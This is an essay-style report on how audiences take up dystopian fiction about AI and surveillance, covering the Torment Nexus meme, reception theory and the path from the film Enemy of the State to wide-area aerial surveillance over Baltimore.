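# Dystopian Science Fiction as Warning and as Model: How Audiences Take Up Stories About AI and Surveillance

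## What it means to read a dystopia as a warning or as a model

Dystopian fiction is set in an imagined society that the author presents as much worse than the audience's own. Surveillance and thinking machines are among its oldest subjects, and its authors usually intend it as a warning. Some readers and viewers nevertheless come away wanting to build what the story describes. The stock phrase for this, "Torment Nexus", comes from a two-line joke posted on Twitter on 8 November 2021 by Alex Blechman, a game designer who also writes for the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. In the first line, a science fiction author recalls inventing the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale. In the second, a technology company announces that it has finally created the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

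Blechman accuses technology companies specifically of understanding what a story was for and using it as a product idea anyway. The company he imagines credits the book as its source and calls it a classic. It cannot have missed the warning, because the warning is the book's title.

The likely target was Meta, Facebook's owner, which had presented its plans for a "metaverse" about two weeks earlier. Meta had taken the word from Neal Stephenson's satirical novel *Snow Crash*. *What Is 'Torment Nexus?'* (2022), an explainer on Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet jokes, makes the connection to Meta and gives two early uses of the phrase. One was about MoviePass, a cinema subscription service that planned to track customers' eyes to check that they were watching advertisements, much as in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. The other was about Netflix, which announced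 a reality show based on *Squid Game*, its own drama about people who play children's games to the death for money.

Netflix copied *Squid Game* openly, but the explainer shows only a resemblance in the case of MoviePass, and a company that wants proof that people watch its advertisements could easily have had the idea without a television drama. People commonly use "Torment Nexus" for both kinds of case. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the phrase as "a fictional dystopian invention that inspires or resembles an unwanted later real-world creation". Blechman's joke was about copying, but a person who calls a new product a Torment Nexus may mean only that it reminds them of a film. The dictionary's examples run from the original tweet to 2024 and include a *PC Gamer* headline and a blog post in which the novelist Charles Stross apologised on behalf of his profession for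 having created the Torment Nexus.

### A judgement and a device

A dystopian story conveys a judgement of a society, and it usually also describes a device or institution that works. The telescreen in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is a wall screen that shows broadcasts and watches the room at the same time. Orwell clearly condemns the Party that installed it, but with few changes his description of the always-on, two-way screen could describe a consumer product. A reader can consistently loathe the Party and still like the idea of using such a screen to talk to a sister in Australia.

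Film makes the second half more vivid because the audience sees the device in use. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, calls a technology shown working this way a diegetic prototype. The plot often needs the device to work well, since a surveillance system that kept breaking down wouldn't frighten the audience.

In this report, *uptake* means whatever an audience does with a story, whether they fear it, admire it, argue from it, copy something in it, or ignore it. *Reading as warning* means taking the story as a reason to prevent or restrain what it shows. *Reading as model* means taking a device, an institution or a way of acting in the story as something to build or imitate. The same person can read a story both ways. For example, someone who learns from a film's hero how to dodge cameras is using the film as a model because they accepted its warning.

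### What the maker meant and what the audience made of it

Stuart Hall, a founder of British cultural studies, gave the standard account of how audiences can interpret a work differently from its makers. He first set it out in a discussion paper for the University of Birmingham, *Encoding and Decoding in the television discourse* (Hall, 1973), and then in a better-known version, *Encoding/Decoding* (Hall, 1980). He wrote about television, mostly news and current affairs. Producers "encode" an event by turning it into a story, using their own knowledge and assumptions and the conventions of the medium. Viewers "decode" the story using their own knowledge and assumptions, which may differ from the producers'. Producers can make a preferred meaning the easiest to arrive at, but they cannot guarantee that viewers will arrive at it. The encoding still limits what a programme can plausibly mean,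 so viewers cannot read whatever they like into it.

Hall then proposed three positions that a viewer might take:

- In the *dominant* position the viewer takes the preferred meaning whole.
- In the *negotiated* position the viewer accepts it in general and makes exceptions closer to home. Hall's example is a worker who agrees, watching a debate on inflation, that everyone must accept lower pay for the good of the country, and who is still quite willing to strike for a rise.
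- In the *oppositional* position the viewer understands the preferred meaning and rejects the whole frame, for instance by hearing "class interest" each time a speaker on television mentions the "national interest".

The negotiated position fits dystopian fiction well. Someone can leave a film about total surveillance convinced that it is monstrous, then go home to a doorbell camera that films the street. Like Hall's worker, this viewer sincerely holds the general principle but makes a local exception. In many Torment Nexus cases, an engineer or executive may likewise agree that the fictional version was terrible but believe that their own version, run by decent people, is the exception. An observer cannot tell from the finished product, or from its resemblance to the film, whether its maker reasoned this way or missed the point.

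Hall distinguished viewers who cannot follow a programme's literal meaning, because its terms or argument are too hard, from the more common viewers who follow it but decline to take it as intended. In *Audiences and interpretations*, the media researcher Sonia Livingstone likewise asks that studies keep comprehension and interpretation separate. For dystopias, this means a researcher should find out whether a viewer noticed the warning before counting that viewer among those who rejected it.

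Hall called the three positions in his scheme hypothetical and wrote that they "need to be empirically tested and refined". He also assumed that the preferred meaning of a programme supports the established order, so that a viewer who opposes the programme opposes those in power. That assumption often fails for dystopias. If a novelist attacks police surveillance and a reader finishes the book thinking the police were right, the reader has opposed the book and sided with authority. Carolyn Michelle's *Modes of Reception*, which tries to combine several rival schemes, adopts a remedy from the Danish media scholar Kim Schrøder, which is to record whether the viewer agrees with the work and judge separately what that agreement does politically.

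Michelle also argues that Hall's categories mix up responses to a work's form with responses to its content, a problem that matters more for films full of attractive machines. Her main example is the best-known application of the categories, a study by David Morley and Charlotte Brunsdon of how different groups watched *Nationwide*, an early-evening BBC news magazine. Morley classed a group of bank managers as dominant readers and a group of black further-education students as largely oppositional. Michelle went back to their comments and found that the managers had called the programme patronising tea-time entertainment and the students had called it boring rubbish. Both groups were mostly criticising the programme's quality and said little about its politics.

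Researchers can easily make the same mistake with science fiction by treating a comment on a film's craft as a response to its message. A viewer who says "The interface looked amazing" may not want to live under the government that uses it, and one who says "It was a silly film" may still accept its warning. Michelle adds that viewers can sneer at how a programme is made and still accept its politics uncritically. Her scheme therefore separates four modes of response. Viewers in the *transparent* mode treat the story as real while they watch, and in the *referential* mode they compare it with their own experience. In the *mediated* mode they attend to how it was made, and in the *discursive* mode they engage with its message. People can move between modes. Michelle interviewed 22 New Zealanders about the American comedy *Murphy Brown*. One of them, a social worker, explained the heroine's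 trouble with her baby as she would a real mother's, then discussed what advice she could give her.

### Getting lost in one story, and living with many

That social worker knew that Murphy Brown did not exist, but for a few minutes it made no difference. Psychologists call this state *narrative transportation*, in which a story absorbs a person's attention, feelings and mental imagery. A bus passenger engrossed in a thriller, for example, may miss their stop. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a questionnaire to measure this absorption. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs in line with the story and thought better of its protagonists. A later review, Green and Appel (2024), lists lower resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from transportation.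 The idea is that a person busy imagining a scene is less inclined to argue with it.

Researchers still usually measure transportation, or absorption in a story, with a self-report scale, Kaitlin Fitzgerald notes in *Narrative persuasion*. She adds that both true and invented stories can transport people. If a study only measures absorption and belief together, prior agreement could explain part of the link between them, because people become absorbed more easily in stories they already agree with.

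It is unclear which way transportation should push the audience of a dystopia. "Beliefs in line with the story" could include the belief that the regime is evil, but also that the machine works, that it is coming soon, or that people will get used to it. An absorbed viewer might adopt all of these beliefs at once, so the same absorption could help the story work both as a warning and as a model.

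Cultivation theory, which the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s onwards, holds that long exposure to recurring portrayals gradually shapes what people believe about the real world. For example, someone who watches a crime drama most evenings may come to think that murder is far more common in their town than it is, even though no single episode persuaded them. Applied to AI, the theory would predict that people who have seen dozens of rebellious robots will find it natural to expect robots to rebel, whatever they thought of any particular film. Researchers typically test cultivation by comparing heavy viewers with light ones, who also tend to differ in other ways, such as age and time spent at home.

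### Six outcomes

Morley defined reception as how audiences read messages, make sense of them and "act on those meanings" in their own lives. Schrøder (2019) quotes this definition in *Audience Reception Research in a Post-broadcasting Digital Age*, along with an old complaint by Elihu Katz and Tamar Liebes that scholars who studied popular texts knew nothing about audiences, and those who studied effects knew nothing about the texts. Research on dystopian fiction is still partly divided in this way. It also has no agreed measure of a story's effect, and the studies look at six outcomes that are easy to confuse.

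| Outcome | What a researcher asks or records |
|---|---|
| Fear | How worried the viewer feels, during the film or later about the real technology |
| Support for a technology | Whether the viewer would permit, fund, buy or use it |
| Judgement of likelihood | How probable the viewer thinks it is, and how soon |
| Ease of imagining | How readily, and in how much detail, the viewer can describe such a future |
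| Political action | Whether the viewer votes, protests, signs or campaigns, or intends to |
| Imitation in design | Whether somebody built a thing on the pattern of the story, and took the pattern from there |

None of these can stand in for another. A person may fear a technology and use it daily. Scenes that are easy to imagine tend to seem likely, but a viewer can picture a robot uprising in great detail and give it no chance of happening. A viewer who thinks a technology is coming could take that as a reason to regulate it or to build it before a competitor does. Unlike the other responses, imitation in design is limited to the very few people who design surveillance systems, so a survey of the general public could miss it altogether.

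An invented film shows how the six can occur together. In *Warden*, a block of flats has an AI that listens through the walls. It calls an ambulance when a tenant falls, but it also reports tenants who complain about the landlord, and those tenants disappear. A woman who makes medical devices, and whose father lives alone, goes to see it. She leaves frightened. She thinks landlords will have something like this within ten years, and she can now describe exactly how it would work. The next day she signs a petition against microphones in rented homes. She also decides she would pay for the fall detection, and by the weekend she has sketched a version for her father that sends no recordings to anyone.

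She has read *Warden* as both a warning and a model without contradicting herself. Suppose a researcher used a single scale, from plus three for a pure warning to minus three for a pure model. Her petition would raise her score and her sketch would lower it, so she would score about zero, the same as the man in the next seat who slept through the film. Averaging over the whole audience would not help. If three hundred people saw *Warden* and only she went home and designed a listening device, the average would show that the film worked as a warning, even though the device would still exist.

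## Why readers might admire what an author condemns

The woman who copied the fall detector from *Warden* had understood the film. Critics usually suspect that real engineers and executives who copy fiction have misunderstood it. Charles Stross, the British novelist who apologised for the Torment Nexus, made the best-known version of this charge. Other writers attribute the copying to the way films show machines, to authors who make the machines exciting, or to a society that would have built them anyway. Each explanation implies something different about audiences, so evidence about audiences can help to choose between them.

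### Mistaking a dystopia for a road map

In a talk in Stuttgart in November 2023, Stross argued that today's technology billionaires read science fiction as teenagers, are rich enough to build whatever they liked in it, and misunderstood or forgot what its authors thought of it. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted, Stross claims that they read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s, which are mostly about hackers in a world of corporations with too much power, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". A blog post, *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), gives a longer extract in which he makes a similar criticism of government. Politicians had just met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety, and Stross thought that rich men were steering policy on privacy, data mining, face recognition and language models by "half-remembered fictions they read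 in their teens".

A reader who misunderstood a novel would not have known, even on finishing it, what its author thought of the surveillance in it, while a reader who forgot would have known at sixteen but remember only the cameras at fifty. To test Stross's claim, a researcher would at least have to ask people who admire a fictional device what it does to the characters.

Stross named his examples in an essay for Scientific American (2023) about billionaires who try to build the science fiction of their youth. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars and Jeff Bezos wants giant orbital habitats. Peter Thiel funds research into AI, life extension and "seasteading" (founding settlements at sea). Mark Zuckerberg had spent 10 billion dollars on the metaverse.

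The blogger Noah Smith went through Stross's list of billionaires' projects and found hardly any Torment Nexuses on it (*In defense of science fiction*, Noahpinion). Novelists have mostly treated space settlement and longer lives as good things. Fiction about AI includes the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but also the likeable robots of *Star Wars* and *WALL-E*, and the people who build AI say they want the likeable kind. Smith concedes that Neal Stephenson makes fun of seasteading in *Snow Crash*. The metaverse comes from the same satirical novel, so Stross's evidence about dystopias comes largely from one book.

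The billionaires' accounts of their own reading also support Smith. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan collected their declared favourites in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* and found that Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg had all praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which depict a socialist utopia where benevolent, superintelligent machines run everything and nobody has to work. In January 2026 Musk told Pentagon leaders "We want to make Star Trek real", according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). These men do use fiction as a model, but the fiction they name is mostly hopeful. As employers who dislike unions, they may well be misreading Banks, who was a socialist, but they are not mistaking a dystopia for a utopia.

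In the same essay, Stross also makes an argument about values. American science fiction, he writes, took shape in the magazines of Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories* in 1926, and John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971. The genre combined faith in technical fixes with a dream of business success and a taste for conquering frontiers. Later writers recycled this material to please an audience that expected it, and Stross compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models. Boys who grew up on these stories absorbed their politics as well as their visions of space travel.

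Smith points out that this is nearly the opposite of the Torment Nexus charge, because these readers would have understood Gernsback and Campbell correctly. He also suspects that people choose the books that suit them. Keen readers of such fiction would share its politics under either Stross's explanation or Smith's, so a survey that found this correlation would not show which explanation is right. To find out, a researcher would have to measure people's views before they read the books, or assign the books at random.

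Casey Michael Henry repeated the charge of misreading in a *New York Times* essay in November 2025. The technology industry, he wrote, was delivering things that late twentieth-century science fiction had described, and seemed "bizarrely unaware" that many of them came from satires and dismal visions of human stupidity. Satire gives readers an extra chance to go wrong, because a satirist may describe a ghastly product in the cheerful voice of its advertisement, and a reader who misses the tone misses the author's judgement. If missed tone explains the misreading, audiences should misread deadpan satire more often than they misread a book like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose hero is tortured.

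However, Henry infers from the products that the borrowers missed the point, and a marketing department might knowingly borrow from a bleak film because customers recognise it and like how it looks. To show that a borrower missed the point, a critic needs the borrower's own account of the story, preferably from before anyone complained.

### William Gibson and the people who built cyberspace

Gibson has described the experience from the author's side. He coined the word "cyberspace", and in his novel *Neuromancer* (1984) hackers plug their nervous systems into a shared, computer-generated space where corporations keep their data. By 1989 engineers at Autodesk, a Californian software company, were trying to build something like it. In *Queen Victoria's Personal Spook, Psychic Legbreakers, Snakes and Catfood* (Wershler-Henry, 1989), Gibson said they "just don't understand". He had wanted a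 metaphor for his "deepest ambivalence about media in the twentieth century", and in his telling the engineers reacted with "Let's plug it all in!" He also looked at a photograph of a sensor-lined glove from a NASA virtual reality project and suggested an obscene use for it. Thirty-two years before Blechman's tweet, his friend Tom Maddox, also a science fiction writer, told him to put it in his book and someone would build it.

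Gibson complains that the engineers took a figure of speech literally. This suggests that a reader's occupation should matter. Given the same novel, engineers would talk more than other readers about how the device works and less about what it stands for, whether or not they liked the society that used it.

Gibson's word may not fully settle the matter. Maddox argued in the same interview that an author who explains his own book is "just another interpreter". He also said that cyberspace "is not an analogue of something" and that it was interesting because it was a new category. If Maddox, a professor and Gibson's close friend, did not read cyberspace as a metaphor, the engineers were hardly careless to miss one. Gibson had also claimed only ambivalence, which includes some attraction, and the people at Autodesk may have shared that attraction without the dread.

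Five years later, Rosenberg (1994), in *The Man Who Named Cyberspace*, suggested to Gibson that some readers embraced his future while others saw a nightmare. Gibson answered that "dystopia's a relative thing" and that many people lived in such wretched conditions that they would find the world of *Neuromancer* "a raging utopia". In an online discussion, *How William Gibson Keeps His Science Fiction Real* (2019), a reader said that one of Gibson's later books had seemed like the first dystopian novel set in a place where they wanted to live.

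If Gibson is right, a reader can understand a dystopia fully and still want some of it, because the reader compares it with a different life from the author's. Smith mentions a parallel outside science fiction, Michael Lewis's *Liar's Poker*. Lewis wrote it as a cautionary tale about the bond traders of the 1980s, but readers deluged him with questions about how to become one. They may have understood the warning. Lewis described people who behaved badly and made a great deal of money, and some readers wanted the money. On this account, people who admire a dystopia should do as well as anyone else on questions about what the author meant, and those with the least safety, money or freedom should find the most to like.

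Engineers already working on virtual reality also used *Neuromancer* to show other people something that did not yet exist. Gibson told BookBrowse that their work was hard to describe, so when people asked what virtual reality was, the engineers would reply "Well, read this."

### How a film demonstrates a machine that nobody has built

David Kirby's theory of diegetic prototypes, set out in his 2010 article *The Future Is Now*, explains how fiction can do this. The name comes from "diegesis", film scholars' word for the world inside a story. That world includes a radio that a character switches on but not background music that only the audience hears.

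The theory starts from the difficulty inventors have in persuading investors, officials and the public to want something they have never seen and to believe it can work. An inventor can build a real prototype, but that costs money and the prototype may fail during a demonstration. Film-makers, sometimes advised by a scientist or engineer with an interest in the technology, control everything in the shot, so their version always works. The plot gives somebody an urgent need for it, and the characters use it as casually as a telephone, which makes it look like a normal part of life. Viewers have watched something close to a product demonstration, in which the technology appeared necessary, workable and benign. If enough of them want it, or if one of them has money to invest, the developers have a better chance of building it.

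A dystopian film can make a good case for the surveillance system it condemns. Suppose the police in a film use a city's cameras to find a kidnapped child in ten minutes, and later use the same cameras to find a journalist. The audience has now seen a good reason to have the system and has seen it succeed twice. The film's only argument against it is that the people in charge can't be trusted with it. A viewer in Hall's negotiated position can make an exception for their own police force or company and still believe that the system is useful and works.

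Kirby's theory therefore predicts that people who watch a device work will think it more feasible, and perhaps more useful, than people who watch it break down, even if both groups find the society on screen appalling. An experimenter could test this with two edits of the same film.

Kirby mainly studied production, including the work of the adviser who helped design the gesture-controlled screens in *Minority Report*. This kind of evidence can show that a consultant hoped to create demand, but not how many viewers came to want the device or whether investors would have paid for it without the film. Many machines that work on screen have not become ordinary products, including the flying cars that films have shown for decades. A good demonstration may help a technology that engineers can nearly build and somebody already wants to sell, but do very little for others.

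Novelists can produce the same effect by accident. When Rosenberg asked Gibson why the computers in his books never froze and the network never went down, Gibson said that he had been "a total innocent" and that it had not occurred to him that the equipment might fail. Decades later, in VICE's *William Gibson Talks Cyberpunk, Cyberspace, and His Experiences in Hollywood*, he said that the only personal computer he had seen when he wrote *Neuromancer* was a cheap machine hooked to a thrift-shop television, and that imagining computers as "these sexy and powerful beasts" took a leap of faith.

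### Writers who make the machine attractive

Vajra Chandrasekera, a Sri Lankan novelist, thinks authors should accept some of the blame for this appeal. He enjoys the Torment Nexus joke but says it "elides culpability", because it lets writers claim that they were only warning people and never meant the thing to sound cool. "You kind of did, a little bit," he says. The Daily Omnivore, a website, quotes the remark without a source. He probably made it on Himal Southasian's *Southasia Review of Books podcast #06*, whose notes list the meme.

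He argues that writers make the dangerous thing exciting because they want readers to enjoy the book, and that they cannot then disown the excitement. Stross supplies evidence for this in the passage that Willison reposted, where he admits that writers like the Torment Nexus because it is "a cool setting for a noir detective story". In 2017 he had described his colleagues as biased towards "the shiny surface of new technologies" at the expense of how people would use them, in the announcement of a talk that Boing Boing (2017) reproduced. Ernest Cline, who wrote *Ready Player One*, a novel about people who escape into a virtual world, went further and announced in 2024 that he would launch a metaverse platform himself.

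A writer could reply that the warning depends on making the technology attractive. Societies rarely install something that everybody finds repulsive, so a novelist who wants to explain how people came to accept a listening device has to make the reader feel why they wanted it. Chandrasekera's charge also holds only if the glamour made some readers want the device when a plainer description would not have. An experimenter could test this by writing two versions of a story with the same plot and ending, describing the machine lovingly in one and drably in the other, and asking readers of each whether they would like to own one.

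Jo Lindsay Walton, a researcher at the University of Sussex, takes the gloomier view that tone makes no difference. In a passage that The Daily Omnivore quotes, he suggests that science fiction can perhaps stimulate innovation but not suppress it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. If he is right, an ugly description of a device will give an inventor the idea just as a beautiful one would, and warnings will tend to increase the number of people who consider building it.

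Thinking about an idea is far from acting on it, though, and novels do sometimes seem to turn readers against what they depict. Smith's example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the 1852 antislavery novel, which seemed to affect national politics in the United States. But Harriet Beecher Stowe was attacking an institution her readers already knew about, so she ran no risk of giving anyone the idea. Walton's worry applies to stories that introduce something new.

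### Whether fiction is to blame at all

In an interview that the technology writer Ben Werdmuller quotes, the English novelist China Miéville argues that science fiction is not to blame when the rich and powerful care more about settling Mars than about sorting out the world. He calls their priorities a "societal and personal derangement." He also thinks it is a mistake to read science fiction as if it were about the future, because "It's always about now." Werdmuller agrees and holds the audience responsible. He points to the film of *Starship Troopers*, which its director intended as a satire of fascism but which some viewers loved for the fascism.

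Miéville makes one claim about what stories mean and another about what causes people's behaviour, and either could be true without the other. Gibson agreed with him about meaning. In 1989, the year he was complaining about the engineers at Autodesk, he called *Neuromancer* a book "about the present" in *High Tech High Life* (Gibson and Leary, 1989). People still used the book as a specification, even though it was about the 1980s. Kim Stanley Robinson, another novelist, takes a middle position in The MIT Press Reader's *It's Science Over Capitalism*, where he describes science fiction as both prophecy, which is always wrong, and metaphor, which is always right.

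Miéville's causal claim depends on whether the billionaires would have done the same things if they had never opened a novel. The history of the internet gives him some support. According to an essay on Longreads, corporations owned Gibson's cyberspace from the start, whereas the early public internet was fairly open, and a teenager could compete with large firms before companies came to dominate it. That is a strange order of events if Silicon Valley was following *Neuromancer*, and the wish to make money explains the result well enough. Wang and Farrell (2026) describe a similar mismatch in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* They argue that the industry likes to invoke the confident space stories of Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, while the world increasingly resembles Dick's paranoid novels. In both cases, a dystopia seems to be arriving without anyone having used it as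 a plan.

Boucher and McAvan give fiction a smaller role. They think that Banks and others provide "ideological readymades", stories that executives can use to justify a project or to paint an appealing picture of where it leads. They do not think that the heads of technology companies are simply trying to turn novels into fact. Stross said something similar at the start of his Stuttgart talk. In the lines that Werdmuller (2023) quotes in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, Stross speaks of science fiction "providing justifications for the craziness".

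A historian could test whether fiction gives people their ideas or mainly gives them justifications by looking at when it turns up. It should appear early, in notebooks and design meetings, if it is a source of ideas, and later, in speeches, product names and appeals to investors, if it is mainly a justification. Even in the second case, it wouldn't follow that fiction is free of blame, as Miéville holds, because a story that helps raise the money for a machine has helped to build it, whoever had the idea.

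Boucher and McAvan also cite the commentator Sam Freedman, who believes that technology leaders see cyberpunk settings as prophecies of a world they must try to escape. If he is right, these readers took the warning seriously but responded by looking for a way out for themselves. A survey that measured only whether they found the story frightening would group them with people who want to prevent such a world.

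### Danger because the plot needs it

There is a reasonable argument that readers need not heed a fictional warning, though the critics so far have mostly assumed that they should. Smith touches on it when he remarks that writers put conflicts on Mars colonies because they "need to have some sort of plot". Few people would read a novel in which a household AI runs the home well and everyone is content. Novelists therefore write about household AIs that go wrong, and they would do so whether the real chance of that was ninety per cent or one per cent.

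A novel about an AI disaster may be much more frightening than a safety inspector's report, but it contains far less information about how likely the danger is. Suppose that nine in ten novels about household AI would end in disaster if the technology were dangerous, and that eight in ten still would if it were harmless, because disasters sell. A reader who starts out thinking that danger and safety are equally likely, then picks up one such novel at random and finds a disaster, should raise their estimate of danger from 50 per cent to about 53. Suppose instead that the reader sees an inspector's report, and that inspectors condemn nine in ten dangerous systems but only one in ten harmless ones. A bad report should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 90.

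Stross provides the best support for this defence. In Scientific American he describes himself and his colleagues as popular entertainers trying to earn a living, and he calls any foresight in their work "strictly coincidental". This is hard to reconcile with his complaint, in the same essay, that we face "a future we were all warned about". If writers choose their disasters to entertain, an engineer who likes the machine in a novel and ignores the ending is treating the book as entertainment, much as Stross does.

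The defence that an author needed a plot works only against a story that the reader treats as a forecast. A novelist can also give reasons, which a reader can check without knowing why the author chose the subject. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, nobody can tell when the police are watching through the telescreen, so people always behave as if they were. The same reasoning applies to any camera with an unseen operator, even if Orwell needed a plot. People who dismiss a whole worry as "just science fiction" skip this check, and the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger has criticised scientists for dismissing worries this way.

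Plots need working machines as much as they need disasters. Gibson's hackers, for example, could not have robbed anyone if their computers had kept freezing. A reader who attributes the catastrophe to the demands of the plot should therefore be just as sceptical about how well the technology works. Researchers can use this to tell principled sceptics from people who are making excuses. Principled sceptics will discount both the harm and the performance, whether they dislike a technology or hope to sell it.

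## Surveillance and AI products traced to dystopian stories

Journalists often trace a product to a film or novel because the two look alike, as people did with MoviePass and *Black Mirror*. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

- *The maker's word.* Somebody who worked on the technology says that the story gave them the idea. The statement counts for more if they made it early, or if they gained nothing by making it.
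- *Timing.* The makers knew the story before they had the idea. A film can come out before a product and still come out after the research behind it.
- *Design.* The story changed what they built, so that the product has some feature that engineers working from the practical problem alone would probably have left out.
- *Necessity.* Without the story, nobody would have built the thing, or they would have built it much later.

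Necessity is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun history without the film. The best available evidence is whether other people were building the same thing for reasons unrelated to the film. A technology can pass the other tests and still fail this one. For example, an architect may have taken up her profession because of a film, but the town that hired her would probably have got a new library anyway.

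### Enemy of the State and the camera that watches a city

The most detailed case comes from a June 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council by Arthur Holland Michel, who co-directed the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College and wrote *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), a book about aerial surveillance. The case involves *Enemy of the State*, a 1998 thriller in which Will Smith plays a Washington lawyer who ends up with evidence that a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA) was involved in the murder of a congressman. The agency hides cameras in his smoke detector, puts trackers in his clothes, taps his phone, and follows him with a satellite that can apparently watch the whole Eastern Seaboard at once. Michel calls the satellite the film's most compelling feature.

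One man who saw the film that year worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in California. The satellite thrilled him, and as the credits rolled he rushed home and left his supervisor a message: "I have a great idea. Call me." Abrego (2019), in *Hollywood, Surveillance Technology, and Privacy Concerns*, reports another talk in which Michel said that everyone else in the cinema was "no doubt terrified". Michel was guessing, and some of them may have enjoyed the satellite too.

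The Livermore team strapped a few digital video cameras together, put them on a helicopter and pointed them at the ground. Michel told Goldstein (2019) that in one early test they flew over a petrol station in the San Fernando Valley. According to Aviation Today's *Persistence on Patrol* (2013), the laboratory then built a series of sensors whose resolution grew from 2 megapixels to 66 between 2002 and 2004. It called the project Sonoma. *Surveillance on the Fly*, an article in Livermore's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, describes continuous video of an area the size of a small city, sharp enough to track 8,000 moving objects.

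The team wanted to watch suspected nuclear sites abroad and see who came and went. They wanted to use satellites, as in the film, but the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, balked at the cost of a prototype.

The war in Iraq changed their prospects. By 2003 insurgents were killing American soldiers with home-made roadside bombs, and the CIA asked JASON, a secretive group of civilian scientists who advise the government, for a solution. Armour could help protect soldiers in their vehicles, but the CIA also wanted to find the bombers, who looked like everyone else in the city. At one meeting, Michel says, a scientist wished aloud for a way to watch the whole city at once. John Marion, who led the Livermore project, stood up and said he had one. It is unclear from Michel's talk whether Marion was also the man in the cinema.

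### Following a person backwards in time

Engineers call the technique wide-area motion imagery. An ordinary drone camera gives a sharp view of one car or doorway but misses whatever happens two streets away. A wide-area system points many cameras at neighbouring patches of ground, and software stitches their pictures into a single image of the city. The aircraft circles for hours while the system records everything in view.

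Suppose a bomb explodes in a market at noon. An analyst finds the spot in the recording and plays it backwards until, at 11.20, a man gets out of a car and leaves something by a wall. The analyst keeps going back, following the car through the streets to the house it left at 10.45, then plays forwards from 11.20 to see where the man went after planting the bomb. The analyst can also follow the other cars that stopped at both addresses that morning, so one explosion can produce a long list of vehicles and buildings.

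Poor video can be enough to track a car. *All Activities Monitored*, Jon Askonas's New Atlantis review of Michel's book, mentions speeds of only two frames a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about seven metres between frames, less than two car lengths, so an analyst can usually tell which dot in the next frame is the same car. A person may also appear only as a dot, and the police then need a closer camera or a visit to the house to identify them.

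The system records everyone in view, and an analyst decides afterwards whom to follow, so nobody had to suspect the driver at 10.45. This makes the system valuable after a bombing, but it also gives the operator a record of where every innocent person in view went that day.

The Army adopted the project in 2005 as Constant Hawk, and the Marines had a version called Angel Fire. The Air Force built Gorgon Stare, named after the monsters in Greek myth whose look turned people to stone. Gorgon Stare combined images from 368 small cameras, each with about 5 million pixels, into a picture of about 1.8 billion pixels, according to a review of Michel's book in Asia Times. *The surveillance technology that will watch us all, all the time*, a passage from the book in Big Think, describes ARGUS, a camera with the same pixel count. It could pick out an object six inches wide from 25,000 feet in a frame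 twice the width of Manhattan.

The results of using these systems in war are secret, so it is uncertain how well they worked. Michel told his audience that Blue Devil, a fleet of four aircraft built around the same idea, was credited with killing or capturing 1,200 suspected insurgents in three years. Asia Times reported the same number as an engineer's online boast, and the Air Force has declined to say what the technology achieved.

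### From the cinema to Baltimore

One of the Livermore team's earliest consultants had done the special effects for *Enemy of the State*, according to The New Atlantis, and he eventually left the entertainment industry for defence work. The technology's promoters used the film to explain the idea in the Pentagon, in Congress and later in police departments. For officials who had seen the film, the satellite served as one of Kirby's diegetic prototypes, because they had already watched it work on screen.

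In 2016 Persistent Surveillance Systems flew the technology over Baltimore. Ross McNutt, an early designer of Angel Fire, had founded the company, and John Arnold, a Texan billionaire, paid for the flights. Because the money was a donation, the police did not need approval from the mayor or the council, and they did not tell them or the public. Michel visited the operations centre, where he saw a live view of 32 square miles and watched an analyst show detectives how he had tracked a group of killers from a shooting. One detective said admiringly, "Oh, my goodness! It's like that movie, Enemy of the State."

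Advocates said that in nine months the system had produced information on 105 crimes and identified 73 people and vehicles as suspects. Those figures count leads and do not show how many cases the police would have solved without the aircraft. Residents were furious when the press revealed the flights, and the city stopped them.

McNutt's company returned in 2020, this time openly, for a six-month trial that Arnold again funded. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore activist group, sued with other residents. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone company's long record of a person's movements. In June 2021, after the city had ended the trial, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to the aircraft and ruled eight to seven that the programme violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.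 The company kept its images for 45 days, and the majority objected that police could go back through them and reconstruct where people had been.

The case does well on *the maker's word*, with some reservations. Many articles repeat the story of the date night, but they all rely on Michel, who began his research about seventeen years after the event. ASDNews' *The Birth of WAMI* (2022), a press release from Logos Technologies, where Marion later worked, dates the idea to 2001 and doesn't mention the film. A defence contractor might well want to leave out a thriller about murder at the NSA. The release may also have its dates wrong. It puts Constant Hawk in Afghanistan in 2006 and in Iraq in 2009, whereas Michel puts Iraq first and Defense Media Network dates the Afghan aircraft to 2009. Michel's account is probably right, since he interviewed the people involved and they had little reason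 to invent the story.

*Timing* fits, because the film came out before the earliest date given for the project. The evidence on *design* is mixed. The film supplied the idea of watching a wide area from above and following moving targets, and the team's first plan even called for satellites. But the project's method of working backwards from an explosion to an unknown person was a response to bombs in Iraq, whereas the agency in the film knows whom it is chasing.

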